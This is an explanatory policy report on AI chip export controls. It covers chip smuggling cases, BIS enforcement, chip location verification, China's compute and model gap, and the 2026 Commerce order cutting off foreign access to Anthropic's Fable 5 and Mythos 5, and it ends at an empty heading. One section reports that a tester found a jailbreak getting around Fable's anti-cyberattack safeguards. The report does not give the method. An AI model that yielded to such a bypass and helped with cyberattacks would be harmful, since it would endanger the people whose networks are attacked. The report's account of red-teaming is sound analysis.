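Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

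Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China that funded the scheme, according to The Dallas Express' *Houston Man Pleads Guilty In $160M Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Ring*. The group could buy the chips without an export license because a sale from one American company to another doesn't require one. It then falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Based on the plea deal, Epoch counts 1,776 chips as having reached China. Federal agents seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash.

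Prosecutors also brought charges, separate from Hsu's plea, against two other men in the same operation. Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT services company in Virginia, was charged with conspiring to violate export law, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle goods, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Prosecutors allege that Gong's group bought chips through stand-ins who gave false destinations, and that workers in American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a company that probably did not exist.

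In a scheme like Hsu's, the first official record of the export is the declaration the smuggler fills in. Before that, the government depends on a seller to notice that a small firm in Texas has ordered an implausible number of data center chips.

The Justice Department announced the pleas on December 8, 2025, the same day that Trump announced the H200 sales to China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company founded in 2023, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch quotes. When Nvidia cataloged Megaspeed's equipment at its data centers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 might be in China, or they might have been in storage or in transit. Epoch treats the number diverted as anything from zero upward.

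The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Late that year, BIS inspectors reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in crates at the company's data center in Malaysia (Tom's Hardware, *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get USD2 billion*). Leaving them unused was odd because such equipment is expensive and loses value every month. But Commerce did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, according to a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

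Singapore's government describes two investigations that barely helped each other. Its police began an inquiry in February 2025 into whether companies had made false declarations when buying servers. They learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the June inspection, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Tom's Hardware, citing The New York Times, had reported that American officials raised concerns with Singapore and Malaysia after the visit to the data center. The two accounts are consistent only if the officials waited about half a year after the visit to raise those concerns.

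The servers had passed through Singapore on the way to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. To find out, they needed records from Supermicro, which gave limited cooperation. Singapore asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and several times from September onward, and the ministry says it has received little. Since Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, its police could pursue only offenses under local law, such as lying to a supplier. In February 2026 they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

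On the American side, the dispute is about how Commerce lost control of the case. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents to say that Kessler had given the company permission to contact them, according to a New York Times report summarized in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents declined to meet, and a Commerce official told the Times that Kessler had instructed them to keep strictly to the rules. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. In their joint statement, the departments described the change simply as the Justice Department taking the lead in a criminal investigation.

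House Democrats asked Commerce for records of these contacts by December 1, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) said no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported as of November 11.

In other server cases, Singapore prosecutors had charged four people and four companies with offenses including fraud by July 2026, and in November they charged a fifth person and two more companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026).

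The Megaspeed case is discouraging for oversight whether or not the company did anything wrong. Although BIS had suspicions, an inspection and the seller's cooperation, and the chips were large physical objects, neither government had publicly accounted for the missing chips two years after the investigation began.

### Unclear rules and a frozen blacklist

For part of this period, officials disagreed about what the rules were. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" was circulating in Washington two days before BIS issued its May 2026 guidance on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Its author argued that the administration had left Chinese companies free to buy the best American chips abroad. BIS maintains that the license requirement never lapsed. Bloomberg reported that administration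 officials disagreed about whether their policy had opened a gap, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

BIS probably has the better legal argument. But a company that thought it needed no license would not have applied for one, so BIS cannot tell from its licensing files how many chips were exported this way. Prosecuting such a company would also be awkward, since its lawyers could point out that government officials had been confused too. In a November 12 letter, senators raised a similar worry about Chinese companies' subsidiaries inside the United States.

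BIS has meanwhile stopped adding names to one of its simplest tools, the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and organizations that exporters generally may not supply without a license. As of July 17, 2026, it had added none since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count reported by S&P Global (2026). The gap began around the time of a trade truce between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, and the truce is the most likely explanation. At the July hearing, Kessler was asked whether BIS should put more effort into rules and less into enforcement. He said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

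A freeze also keeps exporters from learning about new suspect buyers. Exporters everywhere check their customers against the list, whereas a reseller in another country has no way of knowing when Nvidia puts a buyer on its private "no sell" list. Smugglers can replace a shell company in days, so a list that nobody updates for nine months is of little use against them.

### Bigger fines

BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler, and by July 2026 its administrative penalties were already double those of the year before. The maximum civil fine is the greater of about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, has argued that this maximum is too low to deter violators, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

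The settlements Kessler highlighted were with Applied Materials ($252 million, over chipmaking equipment), Cadence ($95 million, over chip design software) and Bosch ($36 million, over microelectronics and automotive software). None of these companies was an AI chip smuggler. Large fines give established companies a strong reason to investigate their customers, which is valuable because BIS relies on those companies for much of its information. But fines do little to deter a shell company with no assets in the United States. BIS has also been doing less to help companies that want to comply, as government training and outreach for exporters has slowed, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*.

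### Chips that report their location

CNAS recommended a larger BIS budget, stricter customer checks by chip companies and more help from intelligence agencies. It also proposed that sellers notify BIS whenever a controlled chip leaves the country or changes owners, which would give investigators a record to compare with what they find in a warehouse. Congress could pay whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does, since insiders at a server company know things that inspectors won't see. CNAS estimates that the SEC's program has helped bring in at least $7 billion since 2011.

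The most ambitious proposal is for the chips themselves to prove where they are. BIS could make this a condition of export licenses, CNAS suggests, by requiring foreign owners to show periodically that their chips are not in China. One method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

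maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away, which would be consistent with a data center across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fiber. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. Satellite positioning is easier to fake and works badly indoors.

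With such a system, BIS might have noticed 50,000 missing chips at Megaspeed within weeks. It would not have known where they were, since a smuggler can keep a chip off the internet. But if thousands of one buyer's chips stopped responding together, BIS would have a strong reason to send an inspector, and it could trace the chips to the seller by their serial numbers. A skilled attacker might extract a chip's secret key and put it in a device in Malaysia that responds in place of the chip in Shenzhen. Hiding a large diversion this way would mean doing it for tens of thousands of chips, which would be a serious engineering project.

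Nvidia has objected to building government controls into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and back doors would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. This is a good argument against a kill switch, because whoever controlled it could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. It is weaker against a chip that only answers a timing request, though any mandatory channel gives attackers something to target. The concern about trust is also real. A few days before Reber's post, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which the company denied, and customers who dislike being tracked could buy from Huawei instead.

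In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built monitoring software that can show customers where their chips are. Installation is optional, so smugglers will not install it. The software's existence suggests that the remaining disagreement is mostly about who must use location checks and who sees the results. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location verification mandatory for exported AI chips.

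More location data would also give agents more leads, and they already have too many. BIS would need people to work out which of the chips that weren't reporting had broken down, which were in storage and which were in Shenzhen. Even when the reported location is accurate, a chip in Johor may be working for a customer in Beijing. To enforce the November rule on overseas data centers, BIS has to know who is renting the chip, and the data center's customer records are more useful for that than the chip's location.

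## Have chip controls slowed AI development in China?

Export controls can slow a country's AI development even if some restricted chips still get through. Chinese companies almost certainly have less compute than they would have had without the controls. But their best models are only months behind the best American ones, and China's own chip industry has grown quickly. People who disagree about whether the controls work are often judging them by different outcomes, such as China's data centers, its models, or Huawei's sales.

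### How much compute does China have?

Chinese companies publish little about their data centers, so outsiders have to estimate what is in them. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Computing equipment turns almost all of its electricity into heat, so the cooling units on a building indicate how much power the chips inside can draw. The images showed four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of equipment. Three seemed to be running, judging partly by the colored blurs that moving fans left in the images. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

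Cottier and Bye's central estimate of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by November 27, which would lower the figure to about 5.5%. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

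Huawei's total output is a better guide to the country as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is about 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the figure reaches only 6%.

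Huawei's biggest shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips will have Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which is suited to processing a user's prompt but worse for generating the answer. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

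Estimates of China's total compute are rougher. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies a total of roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Colossus 2 alone now has about three-quarters of that. But the total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If cloud providers track those rentals, they do not publish the figure, and according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, they do not appear to share it with the US government either.

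### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which run only on servers their developers control. This is a useful but imperfect way to compare China and the United States. China makes the best open-weight models, but some American models are also open and some Chinese ones are closed.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index of AI capability. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. It was still the leading open-weight model on December 3, when the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy chips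 that Moonshot cannot, so a model's capability depends on more than access to chips.

Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. In Epoch AI's capability index, open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from data on how long a task, measured by the time it takes a person, a model can complete half the time. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag implies that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

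2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on questions that are already online, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide. They suggest that the headline gap of about three months understates how far open-weight models lag. All these comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

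Even a ten-month gap is small compared with the difference in compute. Lennart Heim, who studies compute, offered an explanation in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). His forecast that Chinese models would match American ones that year proved too generous, but he argued that the larger American advantage was in total compute. Training one good model takes only part of a developer's compute. On paper, Horinger's chips could do the computation for DeepSeek's V3 in about 35 hours. Developers also need compute for earlier experiments and for serving customers, so a Chinese company could release a model nearly as good as an American one and still be able to run far fewer copies of it.

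### Is China replacing American chips?

The market research firm IDC estimates how many AI chips each company ships in China. This table shows its figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and the 2026 figures come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) and the Chinese news site Ifeng's *Nvidia's Share of China's Data Center AI Chip Market Falls to 34%* (2026). The 2025 shares for the Chinese companies are calculated from their shipments.

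| Company | Share of chips, 2025 | Share of chips, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 3% | 4% |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, to 678,000 chips, while Huawei's rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had included, so the computing power of those shipments is uncertain. Nvidia's total would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents if all the chips were H20s, and about 1.5 million if all were B200s. The higher figure is well above what Huawei will produce in the whole year.

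The 34% figure for Nvidia is also hard to reconcile with what the company has told investors. Nvidia's annual report said it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that it had not shipped a single H200 there despite having licenses and orders. Nvidia's November outlook assumed no revenue from data center compute in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). IDC may be counting less powerful products, or chips that reached China through other sellers. Either would make the figure a poor measure of Nvidia's legal sales of its best chips.

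Chinese chips have made more progress in running finished models than in training new ones. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that domestic chips had passed half of the home market without displacing Nvidia from the most demanding work. This is partly because of software. Developers have spent years writing and fixing code for Nvidia's chips, while Chinese alternatives are "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

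There are signs that this is changing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to be used for training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. According to James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. At full capacity, the site would be much larger than anything Cottier and Bye found, so the part in use is probably small, or their search missed it.

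Gerke reported in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei would struggle to supply that many chips soon. Epoch's projections for the next building at Horinger imply that each 950DT needs about 1.8 kilowatts, so a full gigawatt would power roughly 560,000 of them. Epoch expects Huawei to produce about 320,000 this year for all its customers.

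### Why the cause is hard to establish

It is hard to measure how much chip controls have slowed AI development in China, because nobody can observe how China would have developed without them, and comparing the years before and after them does not help much. BIS issued its first broad chip rule in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Demand for AI chips then surged everywhere, so Chinese companies would have bought, built and spent very differently after 2022 under any policy.

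The controls have also never applied in full, because of legal sales of weakened chips, smuggling, chip rentals overseas and the US government's reversals on the H20 and H200. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the 910C, contained processor dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or obtained by evading the rules. The record since 2022 therefore understates what fully enforced controls would have done, but it may fairly reflect what controls do in practice, since any real policy faces evasion and political reversals.

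Chinese models perform well partly because their developers draw on American research. Chinese developers read American papers, and they can train a model on answers from an American one, a technique called distillation. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this. Distillation lets a developer with less compute copy some of what a richer company paid to discover. If distillation explains much of why the gap between Chinese and American models is small, then Chinese models are close to the frontier partly because American developers keep advancing it, and chip controls could do little about that.

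Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market is harder to interpret because Beijing has its own chip policy. When Trump agreed to H200 sales, the Chinese government was already encouraging companies to use domestic chips. American rules required buyers to use H200s only inside China, according to Tom's Hardware, while Beijing told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. These conflicting rules left the chips stuck at customs. American controls caused some of Nvidia's losses in China, but in this case Chinese officials also helped keep the chips out.

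The best evidence that the controls have had an effect comes from tracing particular shortages to particular rules. Controls on chipmaking machines have left SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, with about half the transistor density of TSMC's leading process. Controls on memory help explain why Huawei designed half of this year's chips around slower memory. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for customers at home.

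### Do the controls bind, or do they backfire?

Supporters of the controls argue that they already limit Chinese developers and will limit them more each year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's chip shortage will get worse because its demand for compute is growing exponentially. It estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) considers Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. Nvidia is also improving its chips and has access to better factories.

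CFR overstates how far Huawei trails Nvidia. It says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. But Epoch estimates that Huawei is producing about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia this year, so a hundredfold increase would bring it to about four times Nvidia's current output. CFR's claim is closer to Epoch's numbers if Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, which would limit its current output to about one two-hundredth of Nvidia's.

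The prediction of a growing effect is testable, because the memory stockpile is running out. It would look wrong if Huawei's output kept rising quickly in 2027 without foreign memory, or if Chinese models kept pace on private tests while the compute gap widened. Raschka's measurements already count somewhat against it. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Three releases are weak evidence of a trend, and each lag was measured at release, when a model is closest to the frontier. Still, these results are not what one would expect if the controls were pushing Chinese models steadily further behind.

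Critics argue that the controls have helped Huawei grow in ways it could not have managed alone. The best-known critic is Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned on November 12, 2026 (Xinhua, *Jensen Huang resigns as president, CEO, board member of NVIDIA*, 2026). In an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors had since become "giants". Huang has valued the market at $50 billion, so the argument also served Nvidia's interests.

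The argument is stronger than its source's motives might suggest. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and they find bugs that Huawei can fix. Better software then attracts more developers. Epoch calls this a potential "flywheel" and says it is still at an early stage. The United States also loses leverage, because a threat to withhold chips means less to a government that has already told its companies to do without them. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that domestic chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has an interest in saying so, and its decision a year later to put off overseas sales suggests the claim was premature.

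China already wanted to replace American chips before the 2022 controls. Huawei released its AI chip software in 2018, and Washington began restricting the company's access to American technology in 2019. If Beijing would have pushed domestic chips just as hard without the controls, the critics are wrong to blame the controls for that push. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, and they ordered H200s when Washington allowed the sales. The critics' case would be much stronger if these developers began choosing Huawei with Nvidia's best chips freely available, or if Huawei started winning large orders abroad.

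Both sides could be right, because controls can leave China short of compute in 2027 and with a stronger chip industry in 2035. How much each outcome matters depends on when the most dangerous or valuable AI systems arrive. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats advanced AI, rather than semiconductors, as the point of the controls, and on that view a shortage over the next few years could be worth the loss of a market. Epoch estimates that, even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The evidence for a large compute shortage this decade is considerably stronger than the evidence that the controls created a rival that would not otherwise exist.

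### Slowing a developer without seeing its work

American officials cannot learn from a chip shortage how Chinese developers are using the chips they have. Satellite images can show that the fans at Horinger are running, but not what the chips there are being used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a know-your-customer scheme, in which companies check and record who is using their chips.

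China's compute is harder for the US government to track when Chinese buyers switch to domestic chips. BIS at least learns the buyer's name when Nvidia makes a licensed sale, but not when Huawei sells a chip. The controls may therefore reduce China's compute while making more of it hard to track.

They also reveal nothing about what American developers are training at Colossus 2, which has about 18 times as much compute as Horinger.

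## Can export controls be applied to an AI model?

Export controls on chips do not apply to an American company that trains a model in the United States. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead applied export law to finished models, ordering Anthropic to block foreigners from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As a result, both went offline worldwide within hours. It is unclear whether the order was lawful. The department withdrew it after eighteen days, and no court ruled on it.

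### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company kept tightly restricted because of fears about hacking, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Fable had safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Before the launch, the US government, the UK government's AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The US government had also approved the release, a person close to the company said in a Reuters story carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

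On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a license from his department. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Export law treats anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident as foreign, except refugees and a few others. The order therefore covered people inside the United States, such as a German chemist working in Ohio or Anthropic's own engineers on work visas.

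Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not barred. Its other models stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable remained offline. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not elaborate on the promise. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies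 and agencies after block* reported that he also reserved the right to change the license requirements again.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company restored access the next day. He said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Fable was somewhat less useful after its return than before. It would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026).

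### Two accounts of the cause

The administration said it imposed export controls because Anthropic would not fix a serious flaw in Fable. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around the model's safeguards. He said the bypass made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon," and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness."

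Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. It also argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists all narrow jailbreaks.

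More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. This is decent evidence that people who defend networks did not consider Fable an emergency. But Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. If Amazon did raise the alarm, it acted against its financial interest, which makes the concern harder to dismiss. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the test results.

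The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration had contacted the company on the Friday the letter arrived. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had hours to examine the claim and decide whether to withdraw a product that, by the company's own count, hundreds of millions of people could use.

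Officials gave several reasons for the order, which imply different conditions for lifting it. If the bypass was the problem, fixing it should have been enough. But the official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which could take weeks. Lutnick's letter cited a third reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, which no patch could entirely remove. Anthropic therefore had to negotiate without a published standard to meet.

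### The legal basis for the order

The order was lawful only if the Export Administration Regulations covered the models, Commerce had a valid ground for requiring a license, and letting a foreigner use a model counted as an export or a similar transfer.

The regulations cover goods, software and "technology," which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. They apply to a huge range of American products, including many that are not on any list of sensitive items. Commerce had previously treated weights and source code as controllable, but according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this was the first time it had treated a model itself that way.

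Lutnick imposed the requirement through an is-informed letter, the tool BIS had used on Nvidia's H20. These letters usually concern particular buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has sent them fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying Chinese customers that might be involved in developing weapons. BIS had never used one to cut off all foreigners.

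His first legal ground was section 744.22 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown considers the concern about foreign intelligence services factually plausible, given what the models could reportedly do. But the order went beyond that concern, because it covered a Canadian hospital as well as a Chinese intelligence agency.

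Commerce could defend the breadth of Lutnick's order by citing the risk of diversion, but this is a weak argument for the order, though a reasonable one for checking customers carefully. Smugglers move chips to China through companies in other countries, and a Chinese intelligence officer could just as easily open an Anthropic account through a front company in Toronto. But the same officer could use a front company in Delaware, which the rules treat as American.

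The second ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. It allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and it mentions informing a person of a license requirement as one way to impose them. This helps Commerce, since an is-informed letter does that. But the provision covers technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, a bipartisan group of four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process and, if not, on what basis he had bypassed it.

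The hardest part is determining what counts as an export. Sending something out of the country is an export, but the regulations also cover the "deemed export," which happens when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person there. The law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a visiting colleague from India, she has exported them to India, even if the designs never leave Texas.

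A release takes place when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either. Whether access to an AI model counts as a release therefore depends on what the foreign person gets.

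### Weights

Export law applies most easily to a model's weights. Sending a copy to a server in Toronto would be an export. Letting a Canadian engineer open the weights in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export to Canada.

But customers do not receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on the weights would so affect the company's foreign employees but not ordinary users. He warns that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and in the long run make it very hard for American developers to hire from abroad.

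BIS had once written a rule for model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which classified them under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The classification covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly 30 times the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3. It excluded models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best downloadable ones. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could send controlled weights to most destinations under a license exception, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

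The classification had little practical effect because it was part of the rule that Kessler told BIS officials in May 2025 not to enforce, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS formally removed 4E091 in its November 2026 rule on chip rentals, Morrison Foerster noted.

Even if fully enforced, 4E091 would not have justified the June order, because it controlled exports of weights and did not cover customers asking a model questions. The government can still restrict weights after its removal, because an is-informed letter under section 744.22 can cover any item subject to the regulations, listed or not. Developers no longer have a public rule specifying in advance which weights need a license, but BIS can still tell an individual company privately that it needs one.

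Export law also exempts published software. Under Section 734.7, software and technology fall outside the regulations once the owner has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a plausible argument for Anthropic, which seems generous. Millions of people could talk to Fable, but they couldn't download it because Anthropic had kept the weights secret. The exception fits a model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 much better, since its weights are free to download.

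The exception gives developers an odd incentive to publish their weights, since publishing can permanently remove them from BIS's control, while guarded weights remain subject to export controls. The exception rests on a sensible principle that the government generally should not restrict people from sharing information that is already public. But legislators were presumably thinking of textbooks and free software, not programs that can break into computer networks.

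### Dangerous answers

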